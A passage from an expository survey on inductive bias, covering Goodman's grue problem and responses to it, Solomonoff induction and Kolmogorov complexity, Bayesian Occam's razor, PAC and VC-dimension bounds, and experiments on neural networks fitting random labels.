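Goodman's own solution relies on how people have used words in the past. He calls a hypothesis *supported* once some of its cases have turned out true, *violated* once some have turned out false, and *exhausted* once no cases remain to check. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are equally supported, and neither is violated or exhausted. To choose between them, Goodman compares how often people have *projected* each word, meaning used it to predict unexamined cases. People have projected "green", and other words for exactly the same things, many times, and "grue" almost never. "Green" is therefore better *entrenched*, and the hypothesis that uses it overrides its rival. If neither of two conflicting hypotheses has the better entrenched words, neither is fit for projection.

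Goodman presents this as a repair to Hume's account, in which predictions come from habits formed by past regularities. Goodman agrees, but observes that Hume never said *which* regularities form habits. For example, every word that Goodman's London audience had heard came before the last sentence of the lecture, but nobody concluded that the last sentence would never come. He traces the roots of inductive validity to "our use of language".

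Entrenchment is a plausible account of what people do, and it needs no theory of simplicity. But it depends on a history of predictions, so it applies poorly to new words. Goodman partly deals with this by letting a new word inherit entrenchment from a related older one. A community that has always projected "grue" is a harder case. Its members would follow Goodman's rule by predicting that emeralds first examined after t will be blue, while English speakers would follow it by predicting green. Both predictions are justified under the theory, though at most one can be right.

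Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that this solution has received surprisingly little attention. The two problems in that title are connected. Everyone who has projected "green" did so before t, about things that were also grue if people examined them before t. A sceptic of Kripke's sort could say that the word meant grue all along, so the long record of projection would be a record of projecting grue. Counting past projections therefore helps only if we already know what people were projecting.

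Goodman thought it was misguided to demand a guarantee that entrenched words lead to true predictions. In his view, people justify the rules of logic by showing that the rules agree with the inferences people accept, and justify particular inferences by showing that they agree with the rules. He thought induction could be justified only in the same way. On this view, the preference for "green" is a fact about the language and its history, which doesn't explain why predictions about emeralds that use "green" should come true.

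### Kinds and properties in nature

In Norton's summary, W. V. Quine proposed that "green" is a natural kind term in our wider scientific picture and "grue" is not, so induction should use only terms for natural kinds. On this view, the preference for "green" depends at least partly on facts about the world, which explains why people can improve their categories by learning more. But the proposal presupposes an account of what makes a kind natural.

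Quine also held that people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that natural selection shaped it to match the world. But if t is still in the future, selection cannot have favored green over grue, because creatures that expect green emeralds and creatures that expect grue ones have so far made the same predictions and survived equally well. As in the toy model of evolution, whichever kind was more common at the start is still more common.

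Norton agrees that outside facts separate "green" from "grue", but he denies that any general rule about kinds is needed. The relevant fact is that gems of one type usually share their physical properties, including colour, and no similar fact holds for grue-like properties. Our knowledge of gems comes from other inductions in chemistry and mineralogy, which rest on further facts.

A supporter of Goodman could reply that the terms of chemistry, and then of every other science, can be redefined in the same way, until no facts remain outside the redefinition. Norton answers that the two descriptions would then no longer conflict. He imagines that overnight every length and duration doubles and every mass halves. Gravity aside, no measurement could reveal the change, because the speed of light and Planck's constant would keep their numerical values. In yesterday's units, an emerald that reflected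 green light at 550 terahertz now reflects infrared light at 275. But every clock, prism and ruler has changed along with it. Norton concludes that "nothing happened" and "everything doubled" are most likely two descriptions of the same facts, like measurements in inches and centimetres. Likewise, if the symmetry between green and grue were complete, choosing one description over the other could not be a mistake.

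This is a good answer to the claim that no theory of induction could favour green. Norton accepts that it leaves open the ordinary question of why anyone should expect gems to keep their colours.

David Lewis gave the appeal to the world its most influential form in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, Lewis held that for any set of possible objects there is a property of belonging to that set. Being grue is then as genuine a property as being green, so Lewis needed a further distinction to pick out the properties that matter, which he called *natural*. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example that being negatively charged is far more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* stresses that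 defenders of naturalness take it to be objective, and suggests "arbitrary" as the opposite of "natural" in this sense, which has nothing to do with being free of human influence.

*Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors* (Bradley, 2020) shows what this would mean for a Bayesian. In a simple example, two emeralds, a and b, are each either green or blue. People examine b before t and a only afterwards. The table gives three priors over the four possibilities.

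| | Every case equal | Favours matching green or blue | Favours matching grue or bleen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both green | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| a blue, b green | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| a green, b blue | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Both blue | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **Chance that a is green, once b proves green** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With the even prior, the colour of the first emerald doesn't change the probabilities for the next. With the middle prior, a green emerald makes the next one more likely to be green, which is how people normally reason. The prior in the last column is built the same way as the middle one, but from "grue" and "bleen", and it makes the next emerald less likely to be green after a green one. Bradley argues that the middle prior is the rational one because it favours uniformity in natural properties.

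Naturalness also offers a way to choose the language in which to measure length. Lewis had noticed that anyone can make a theory as short as they like by inventing a word for "belongs to a world where this theory is true" and stating that everything fits the word. He therefore allowed only natural properties in the basic vocabulary, and Bradley applies the same restriction to priors. "All emeralds are grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen" has the same grammar as "all emeralds are green if observed before t, and otherwise blue". If green and blue are the natural properties, the first sentence has to be translated into those terms, which shortens it to "all emeralds are green".

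That condition is a weak point because, as Pruss (2021) objects in *Naturalness and induction*, green is far from a basic property by the standards of physics. An object is green, roughly, if the light it reflects or emits peaks near a wavelength of 540 nanometres. But an object can reflect one colour and emit another. A red light-emitting diode, for example, may be white when it is switched off, so a definition of colour must say how to combine reflection and emission under normal conditions.

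A defender can answer that naturalness comes in degrees. A definition of "grue" in physical terms includes everything in the definition of "green", plus a second colour and a date. This makes green more natural than grue, but only by comparing the lengths of definitions again, now in the language of physics. It is also unclear whether the properties that are basic in physics are the ones that support good predictions. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* uses separate names for the natural properties that matter in metaphysics and the properties that it is rational to project, so it is a substantive claim that they are the same.

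Bradley notes that Lewis assumed this link to rationality without defending it. Bradley defends it by arguing that favouring natural hypotheses is part of what it is to be rational. He says this has no deeper explanation, just as water is H₂O simply because that is what water is. Someone who does not already prefer natural hypotheses has little reason to accept this defence. But if natural properties exist and support prediction, the preference for green reflects the structure of the world and would apply to every kind of learner.

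### What the learner can reach

Late in his career, Carnap attributed the preference to the learner instead. According to Bradley, he allowed only concepts tied to one of the senses, such as colours for sight. People can see that something is green without knowing the date, so "green" qualifies and "grue" does not. Carnap accepted that creatures with other senses would start from other concepts and could reasonably have other priors.

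Bradley finds this too subjective. If an eye operation let someone see infrared, Carnap's theory would require them to adopt a new prior about what the world is like, and it is hard to see why it should. Bradley also points to jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look and feel alike. In a dispute about whether sciences above physics have their own laws, Jaegwon Kim argued that findings about some pieces of jade do not carry over to jade in general. Jerry Fodor had every reason to resist, but did not reply that findings should carry over because all jade looks the same. Bradley infers that in concrete cases people trust what things are made of over how they appear. That seems right for jade, but people could only do so after chemists had told the two minerals apart, and a learner that has only appearances has to start from them.

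Ebtekar and colleagues also tie the preference to the learner, but to everything it can access, not just its senses. Building on Schurz, they propose that learners should favour what is *accessible*. A method of prediction may be accessible because it is simple or already in common use. It is inaccessible if using it would require a lucky random number or data nobody has seen yet.

The difference between f₁ and f₂ appears when the examples arrive one at a time. After f(4) = 4, a learner can already guess that the output always equals the input. That guess then correctly predicts f(8) and f(11), which a random function would do with probability 1/361. But the learner can't single out f₂ after the first example. That example fits 6,859 polynomials of degree three or less, and picking out f₂ would take information equivalent to the two examples still to come. After the second example, 361 polynomials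 remain, and the learner still can't single out f₂. The learner can write down (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) only after seeing the third example, when there are no examples left for f₂ to predict.

This is a better explanation than length or family size for why f₂ seems tailored to the data. The family x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ has the same defect, because its coefficient −4 comes from the sum of the three observed inputs.

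Ebtekar and colleagues measure how inaccessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. A pointer to *Hamlet* could be the full text, a compressed file, a command that downloads the play, or just its title, if the reader knows where to find a copy. Which pointers work depends on what the reader already has, which they call the reader's *information vantage point*. Vantage points change as knowledge accumulates. An engineer today can point to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, by name, but from the vantage point of 1960 it would have seemed inaccessible.

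Accessibility is therefore relative to the learner. In the community with the altered notation, f₂ is the function that people can guess after one example. Similarly, speakers of "grue" need the date t to define "green", just as English speakers need it to define "grue", so each group finds its own word more accessible. This differs from the earlier dependence on language because a theorist can choose a description language to suit a favourite hypothesis, whereas a learner's vantage point consists of what it has when the data arrive.

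The argument for accessibility also requires weaker assumptions than the other proposals, since it does not depend on accessible functions being more likely to be true. A learner cannot use a method it has no way of finding, so it can at most aim to predict nearly as well as any method it can find. If the target function were f₂, learners with an ordinary vantage point would get the fourth example wrong, but so would every method available to them. An engineer can improve a system's chances by giving it access to everything she knows, some of which may bear on the unseen data, but she cannot give it information about those data that she has no way of obtaining.

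## Weighting hypotheses by the length of their programs

School algebra can express some functions briefly and others not at all. A programming language can describe anything a computer can produce, so it is a better basis for a general preference for short descriptions. In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff used this idea to define a prior over every pattern that a program can predict. Many theorists regard this prior as the ideal inductive bias, but others doubt that it resolves any of the difficulties with "simple" that Goodman's grue and the rival function f₂ exposed.

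### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Write the object as a string x of 0s and 1s, let U be a machine that runs programs (which are also strings of bits), and let |p| be the length of program p. Then

C_U(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a million times. Few strings can be compressed this much. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ binary strings of length n has such a program. For example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

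The definition depends on U, but less than one might fear. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, trace the reason to Solomonoff's notion of a universal machine. Such a machine can imitate any other machine V if it first reads a fixed string v, which Solomonoff called the "translation instructions". Every program for V then works on U at the price of |v| extra bits. If both machines are universal, each can imitate the other, so there is a constant c such that

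|C_U(x) − C_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

This is the *invariance theorem*. The constant depends on the two machines and not on x.

### From lengths to weights

Suppose someone feeds the machine coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ, and Solomonoff's prior gives the program that weight. A 20-bit program gets a weight of about one in a million, and a 60-bit program about one in a quintillion. For the weights to add up to at most 1, the programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another.

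The same weights can arise without a preference for short programs. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, starts with equal weights on all programs of some fixed length T. If a pattern needs only L bits of instructions and the machine ignores the other T − L bits, those bits can take any values, so 2ᵀ⁻ᴸ of the 2ᵀ programs produce the pattern. Its total weight is again 2⁻ᴸ. With T = 100, a pattern that needs 20 bits of instructions is produced by 2⁸⁰ programs, compared with 2⁴⁰ for one that needs 60 bits.

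In Solomonoff's theory each program is a predictor, which looks at the bits so far and gives probabilities for the next one. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that predictor i gives to the whole sequence x, and wᵢ its weight. The learner predicts with the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x)

Bayes' rule shifts weight toward the predictors that gave high probability to what happened. The theory is about sequences, but Bushnaq shows that it also works for learning a function, where the learner sees an input and predicts its label. This requires no assumptions about where the inputs come from, so later inputs can be quite different in kind from earlier ones.

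### The regret bound

The usual score for such predictions is the *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. Because probabilities multiply along a sequence, a predictor's total loss is L(ν, x) = −log₂ ν(x). The mixture's *regret* against predictor i is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that predictor's, and it has a simple limit:

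L(ξ, x) − L(νᵢ, x) = log₂( νᵢ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ)

No term in the sum for ξ(x) is negative, and one of the terms is wᵢνᵢ(x), so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x). For a program of L bits, the regret is therefore at most L bits. This bound holds for every sequence of any length, including one that an adversary chooses.

Suppose a 20-bit program and a 60-bit program both predict with certainty, both have predicted the first 100 bits correctly, and every other program has been ruled out. The mixture lost about 20 bits while the other programs were being eliminated. The odds in favour of the shorter program are still 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion to one, as they were at the start. The two programs then disagree about bit 101. If the shorter one is right, the mixture loses almost nothing more. If the longer one is right, the mixture loses 40 bits on that prediction, for a total of about 60, then follows the longer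 program and loses nothing more.

The bound also limits the number of mistakes. A learner that always guesses the more probable bit is wrong only when the mixture gave the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so each mistake adds at least one bit to the total log loss. On a sequence that a 60-bit program predicts perfectly, the learner makes at most 60 mistakes in a million guesses. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the bound is empty for a sequence shorter than its own shortest program, since it allows a mistake on every bit.

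### What the constant hides

By the invariance theorem, switching universal machines changes each regret bound by at most a constant. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily, but he expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits hardly matters for a text as long as *War and Peace*.

For a small dataset it can matter more than the data. A learner that gives every bit a probability of 1/2 loses one bit per observation, so a bound of 300 bits on total loss guarantees nothing better than coin-flipping over the first 300 yes-or-no examples. By comparison, the full answer to the tennis problem, a yes or no for each of 24 days, takes 24 bits, and a full table for a function in the nineteen-number example takes about 81.

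The constant can also reverse a ranking. If the translation instructions take 100 bits in each direction, the 20-bit program above might need 120 bits on the other machine, while the 60-bit program might need only 10. Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a run of zeros. The shortest program that continues it produces more zeros on a "natural" machine but switches to ones on a "gruesome" machine.

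Defenders answer that the choice of machine stops mattering as the sequence grows. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter make this argument in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), though they concede that for a short sequence one can choose a machine that predicts any finite continuation. A theorem supports their argument by showing that if a computable random process generates the data, then with probability one all Solomonoff's priors converge on the true probabilities.

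Sterkenburg objects that it matters whether the machines or the data are fixed first. If two machines are fixed and the data then grows, the difference between their complexities per bit of data shrinks to zero, but if the data is fixed first, machines can be chosen to make the gap between the two complexities any size. A learner with a finite training set is in the second situation. Also, for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

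The guarantees constrain a prior very little, as a construction used by Leike and Hutter shows. It mixes 99.9% of any computable predictor, however odd, with 0.1% of Solomonoff's prior. The mixture still gives some weight to every program, so it is still universal, and it has at most ten bits more regret than Solomonoff's prior. Yet its initial predictions are almost the same as the odd predictor's.

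A passive learner eventually recovers from a prior like that because it keeps receiving data. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that chooses its own actions may not. They consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using Solomonoff's prior, and give most of the weight to a world where any departure from a fixed course of action brings zero reward forever. As long as that course yields tolerable reward, the agent never departs from it, so it never learns that departing would not have had this consequence.

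Several people have looked for a way to single out the natural machines. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily others can simulate them, but the ranking he wanted does not exist. Requiring a machine to have short translation instructions to and from some reference machine only moves the choice to the reference machine, as Leike and Hutter note. Averaging over machines does not help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a further prior on the machines and proves that, if all universal machines are included, the resulting class of priors is the same as before.

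### Every prior has its language

The tennis problem shows how a prior turns into a preference for short codes. One of the priors described earlier put half its probability on the 109 simple rules and half on the other 16,777,107 sets of days. A matching language uses its first bit to mark which group a hypothesis belongs to. A simple rule then needs seven more bits, which are enough to pick one of the 109 because seven bits can distinguish 128 things. Any other set needs 24 more bits, one to mark each day as good or bad. Simple rules therefore take 8 bits and all other sets take 25.

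Weighting by 2⁻ᴸ makes a simple rule 2¹⁷, or 131,072, times as probable as any other set. The original figure was about 154,000, and the difference comes from rounding to whole bits. But a language of the same form could give short programs to any 109 sets, even ones picked at random. The uniform prior also corresponds to a language, one in which every set takes 24 bits.

Self-delimiting codes of this kind exist for every prior. If each hypothesis with prior probability p is assigned a code length L of log₂(1/p), rounded up, the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all the hypotheses is at most 1, and Kraft's inequality guarantees that a self-delimiting code with those lengths exists. So every prior, good or bad, gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter codes. Solomonoff's prior is distinctive because it covers every pattern that a program can predict.

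### Why no computer can run it

Covering that range makes Kolmogorov complexity impossible to compute. Suppose a program could compute it. Then another program could go through all strings in order, stop at the first one whose complexity is over a million bits, and print it. This searching program would be far shorter than a million bits, but it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. Bauwens and colleagues note that the standard proof also rules out computing the complexity to within a fixed margin of error.

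The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a similar obstacle for prediction in 1963, in a critique of Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave no more than 1/2. The predictor then has a loss of at least one bit at every step. But a program can generate this sequence, so some other computable predictor predicts all of it with no loss. The first predictor's regret relative to the second grows without limit, so no computable learner can have a regret bound against every computable predictor.

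Solomonoff's mixture escapes the argument only because it is uncomputable. Running more programs for longer gives increasingly close lower bounds on the probability it assigns to a sequence. A prediction, however, is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg stresses that approximations to a ratio can move down as well as up. They converge, but there is no general way to tell how close they have come.

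Versions with a limit on time and memory can be run, and Bushnaq proves a weaker bound for one of them. Its expected loss is at most that of any program within the limits, plus the length of that program. But these versions take an enormous amount of computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a scheme that runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit beginning of a program a 2⁻ⁿ share of the time. It can match any short, fast program, but it is slower by a factor that grows exponentially with the program's length, about a million for 20 bits and a quintillion for 60.

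These approximations also undermine the reply to the objection that the prior depends on the choice of machine. Any two of Solomonoff's priors converge on data from a computable source because both are universal, but computable approximations are not universal and need not converge. This is the dilemma in the title of Neth's paper. One cannot answer the objection that the prior is uncomputable by appealing to approximations and also answer the objection that it depends on the choice of language by appealing to convergence in the limit.

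### Whether length does any work

Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theory does not justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, although some advocates think it does. The proof of the regret bound requires only that each predictor have positive weight. If we exchange the weights of the 20-bit and 60-bit programs, the proof still works, but the regret is now at most 60 bits against the shorter program and 20 against the longer one.

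He adds that the link with length depends partly on how the priors are described. The same class of priors results if the machine reads its program from almost any computable random source, not just a fair coin. If the coin landed heads nine times in ten, for instance, a program's weight would depend on its number of heads as well as its length.

The weights on an infinite list of hypotheses do have to tail off, since no more than a thousand of them can have a weight of 1/1,000 or above. So nearly all long programs in any fixed language must have tiny weights. But this doesn't determine which hypotheses come early in the list, and learning depends on that order.

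Sterkenburg also objects that the prior is one more restrictive assumption. Its predictions are sure to converge on the truth only if a computable process generates the data. That assumption is weak by the standards of the subject, but hard to check. One could instead claim only that the mixture does nearly as well as any method people could use, whether or not the world is computable. But then Putnam's argument applies, because people could not use the mixture itself.

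He thinks the ideal is almost no help in designing methods that people actually use. Any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior on some machine with some time limit, so "approximate the ideal" means little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible". He thinks a designer does better to ask which bias a method has and which data it suits. The argument seems right about the guarantees. A preference for short programs may still work very well in practice, but that would depend on how well the language fits the world, which the theorems do not guarantee.

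### Shortness given everything already known

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute measure. They propose measuring a program's length relative to the information the learner already has. Rathmanner and Hutter's 2011 treatise had suggested a similar approach, putting all relevant scientific knowledge at the front of the data so that no sequence is short.

In the new version, the machine U has an extra tape q that holds background information, such as the files on a computer and a snapshot of the web. Let M^q(x) be the probability that U produces output beginning with x when it can read q and coin flips determine its program. A Python program no longer has to include translation instructions, because q already contains Python and the program can refer to it by address. If the 60-bit program from the earlier example is a file in q with a 12-bit address, its weight rises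 from 2⁻⁶⁰ to about 2⁻¹², apart from a fixed factor for the instructions that fetch it.

Two definitions are needed for the main result. The complexity of the data given the background is the log loss of M^q:

KM^q(x) = log₂( 1 / M^q(x) )

The information that a string p contains about x, over and above q, is the number of bits that access to p would save:

MI^q(p : x) = KM^q(x) − KM^(p⊕q)(x)

where p⊕q stands for access to both. Now let μ_p be a rival predictor whose code is p. Theorem 3 of Ebtekar and colleagues states that for all p, q and x,

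L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) + c

where c depends only on U. The term MI^p(q : x) is never below zero by more than a constant, so the regret is also at most MI^q(p : x) plus a constant. In words, a rival can beat the learner only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that the learner's background lacks.

The proof uses the fact that a mixture with background p can run the rival's code, so it does as well as the rival up to a constant. The regret is therefore at most KM^q(x) − KM^p(x) plus that constant. Subtracting KM^(p⊕q)(x) from both terms expresses the difference in terms of the two quantities in the theorem.

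This bound is sharper than one based on length. A rival whose code includes a huge table of random numbers is very long, but it gains no advantage because the table contains no information about the data. Including next year's football results in the code would give a rival an advantage, but nobody can write that code this year. A further theorem makes this limit precise. On average, a program of r bits with access to q and a source of random numbers can put no more than about r bits of new information about the data into any code it writes.

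This answers much of the objection about language. Nobody gets to choose q to suit a favourite hypothesis, and switching between languages already in q requires only an address, which may be a few dozen bits long, whereas a translator might need hundreds.

The constant c still depends on the machine U. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a minimal reference machine that everyone could agree on, accessible from physics and chosen to keep the constants small. This continues the old search for a natural machine, although less now depends on the outcome. The arrangement of q also matters. They mention Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book and is useless because directions to a given book are as long as the book. So it matters which pieces of information are easy to find, and that depends partly on how U reads the tape.

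The objection remains, but it is easier to deal with in this form, because one can at least inspect what a given learner has available, while nobody knows how to settle which language is really the simple one. The guarantee is still comparative. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative will predict much better than M^q, not that M^q will predict well, and two learners with different backgrounds can disagree while each has the same guarantee. The theorem also holds only for log loss. If a learner must guess 0 or 1 each time, some sequence makes every guess wrong, while one of the two rivals "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time.

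One of their examples shows how much a learner's predictions still depend on the set-up. Suppose the learner sees a long run of zeros. If the zeros are part of the sequence it has been predicting, its probability that the next symbol is a 1 approaches 0 as the run grows. If the same zeros are on the tape q as background and the sequence starts afresh, that probability never falls below a fixed positive level. A learner can therefore have all the evidence and still not extrapolate from it, unless whoever sets up the problem treats the past and the future as one sequence.

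### Two boxes behind a tree

Bayesian reasoning also favours simplicity in a way that doesn't depend on weighting hypotheses by length. A flexible hypothesis that could fit many different datasets has to spread its probability over all of them, so a narrower hypothesis that also fits the observed data assigns that data a higher probability.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, illustrates this with a picture of a tree. Part of a box is visible on each side of the trunk, and the two parts have the same height and colour. There could be one box behind the tree or two. MacKay lets a box have 20 possible positions, 20 widths, 20 heights and 16 colours. If there is one box, only one of the 20 × 20 × 20 × 16 = 128,000 combinations produces the picture, so the picture has a probability of 1 in 128,000.

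With two boxes, the heights have to match by chance (1 in 20), and so do the colours (1 in 16). Each box must also happen to have an edge out of sight, which MacKay puts at about 1 in 2 apiece. The picture is then 20 × 16 × 2 × 2 = 1,280 times less probable than with one box. Even if the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the odds end up at more than a thousand to one in favour of a single box.

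MacKay does the same with the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. "Add 4 each time" fits, and so does a cubic rule with fractional coefficients that continues with −19.9 and 1043.8. He compares the family of "add n" rules with the family of cubics, letting the first number, n and the numerators of the fractions range from −50 to 50, and the denominators from 1 to 50. The probability of the data is then about 1 in 10,000 under the "add n" family and about 1 in 400 billion under the cubics, a ratio of about forty million to one.

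MacKay admits that the figures depend on the ranges, but argues that a family with more adjustable numbers is penalised under any reasonable choice of ranges. The penalty is for spreading probability, which complexity in the ordinary sense does not always involve. Suppose the boxes come from a shop that sells them only in matching pairs. The heights and colours of two boxes then agree automatically, the factors of 20 and 16 disappear, and the odds for a single box drop from 1,280 to 4. Similarly, the family of 361 cubics built around f₂ is no more spread out than the straight lines, so this reasoning cannot distinguish them. It can be used to choose between a tight family and a loose one, but someone must first decide which tight families to include.

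## What small hypothesis classes guarantee, and why neural networks do well without them

A small hypothesis class has another advantage, whether or not it suits the problem. Any function in the class that does well on the training data will probably do about as well on new data. For decades this was the standard explanation of why learning from examples works. It doesn't explain why large neural networks generalise well, because they can match almost any training data.

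### How many examples a finite class needs

Suppose a learner uses empirical risk minimisation, which means it chooses the function in its class H with the fewest training errors. Suppose also that H contains a function that is never wrong, so the learner can always find one that fits the training examples perfectly. As before, the m training examples and all future cases are independent draws from one distribution. How large must m be before a perfect fit is good evidence that the chosen function will do well on future cases?

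Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad function gets a single example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that even one of them fits the training data is at most |H| × e^(−εm). That is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

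With this many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every function in the class that fits the training data is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the classes from the nineteen-number example need these numbers of examples:

| Hypothesis class | Number of functions | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 19² = 361 | 89 |
| Polynomials of degree three or less | 19⁴ = 130,321 | 148 |
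| All functions | 19¹⁹ | 590 |

The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the class size, so a class 361 times larger needs just 59 more. But only 19 inputs exist, and all three figures exceed that. The bound is loose here because the only fact it uses about the functions is how many there are. Examples at two different inputs are enough to determine a straight line.

The bound becomes useful when there are many inputs, because 89 examples are enough for any class of 361 functions, even on a trillion inputs. For the class of all functions from n inputs to two outputs, ln |H| is n ln 2, so the bound requires about seven examples per possible input. In the tennis problem with forty yes-or-no attributes, the bound requires 470 examples for the class of 12 quintillion simple rules and about 7.6 trillion for the class of all sets of days.

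If no function in the class is always right, a similar guarantee holds, but the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Capacity

Most useful classes are infinite, so counting their functions doesn't help. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of a shopper who judges mangoes by colour and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every mango is a point in a square, and the learner draws a straight line with the good mangoes on one side. Infinitely many lines are possible, but many give the same labels to any particular set of mangoes.

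The *capacity* of a class is how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. For yes-or-no functions, the usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of labels. Straight lines in the square can split three mangoes in all eight ways if the mangoes don't lie in a row, but they can't split any four in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is three.

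Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that guarantees of this kind require a finite VC dimension, d. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a function's error on the training data and its expected error on new data. If d is finite, then with enough examples the gap is probably small for every function in the class at once, whatever the distribution. If d is infinite, no number of examples ensures this. In their survey of the theory, *Deep learning* (2021), Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin put the largest gap at roughly √(d/m), where m is the number of examples. For common types of neural network, d grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so a useful guarantee requires many more examples than weights.

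A class can also be too small to contain a good function. The learner then *underfits*, and even its training error is high. If the class is too large, the learner *overfits*, matching accidents of the training data that do not recur. On the classical view, error on new data therefore follows a U-shape as capacity grows, and the designer looks for the capacity that minimizes it.

The theorems help only with overfitting. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, learning theory gives a reason to choose a small class but no way to tell which small class avoids underfitting. The straight lines and the rival family of 361 cubics, for example, have the same guarantee.

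The number of examples needed also doesn't depend on how simple the members of a class are. A class of 361 tables of random numbers needs 89 examples too. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who observed in 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental" to such arguments.

Conversely, a class of functions with very short formulas can have infinite capacity. The family sin(ax) has one adjustable number, a, and each function answers "yes" to input x when sin(ax) is positive. This family can match any labels on the inputs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the sign of the sine at each input depends on a binary digit of a/2π, and doubling the input moves to the next digit. The labels yes, no, no, yes become the digits 0110, with 0 for yes and 1 for no, and a final 1 keeps the last sine away from zero. The binary fraction 0.01101 is 0.40625, so a is 2π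 × 0.40625, or about 2.553. The sines of a, 2a, 4a and 8a are then positive, negative, negative and positive. The number of adjustable parameters is therefore an unreliable measure of capacity. Bartlett and colleagues show that adding a tiny ripple to a standard network unit can raise the VC dimension of a one-weight network from a small number to infinity.

### Penalties for larger classes

A learner can choose from several classes instead of just one. In *structural risk minimisation*, which Vapnik proposed, the designer orders the classes from small to large. The learner returns the function that minimises the sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the capacity of the smallest class containing that function.

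The proof divides the permitted probability of failure, δ, among the classes. In the tennis problem with forty attributes, we could give half of δ to the simple rules and half to all other sets of days. The guarantee for a simple rule that fits the data then requires 477 examples instead of 470, because halving δ adds ln 2 to the numerator of the formula. The learner can now represent every set of days, but if only a complicated set fits the data, the guarantee still requires trillions of examples.

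*Regularisation* means accepting a worse fit to the training data in return for lower complexity. In neural networks, weight decay does this by penalising large weights, and dropout does it by switching off random units during training. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, usually counts as regularisation too. On the classical view, a network with more weights than examples should generalise only if such methods limit its complexity.

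### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They trained several networks on the true labels, then replaced every training label with a random class and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The random labels had no connection with the images, so the networks could learn them only by memorizing them.

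The table gives the results with regularisation off. With the true labels, every network fitted the training data perfectly.

| Network | Weights | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
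| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. The networks fit random labels even when random noise replaced the images. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, though nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

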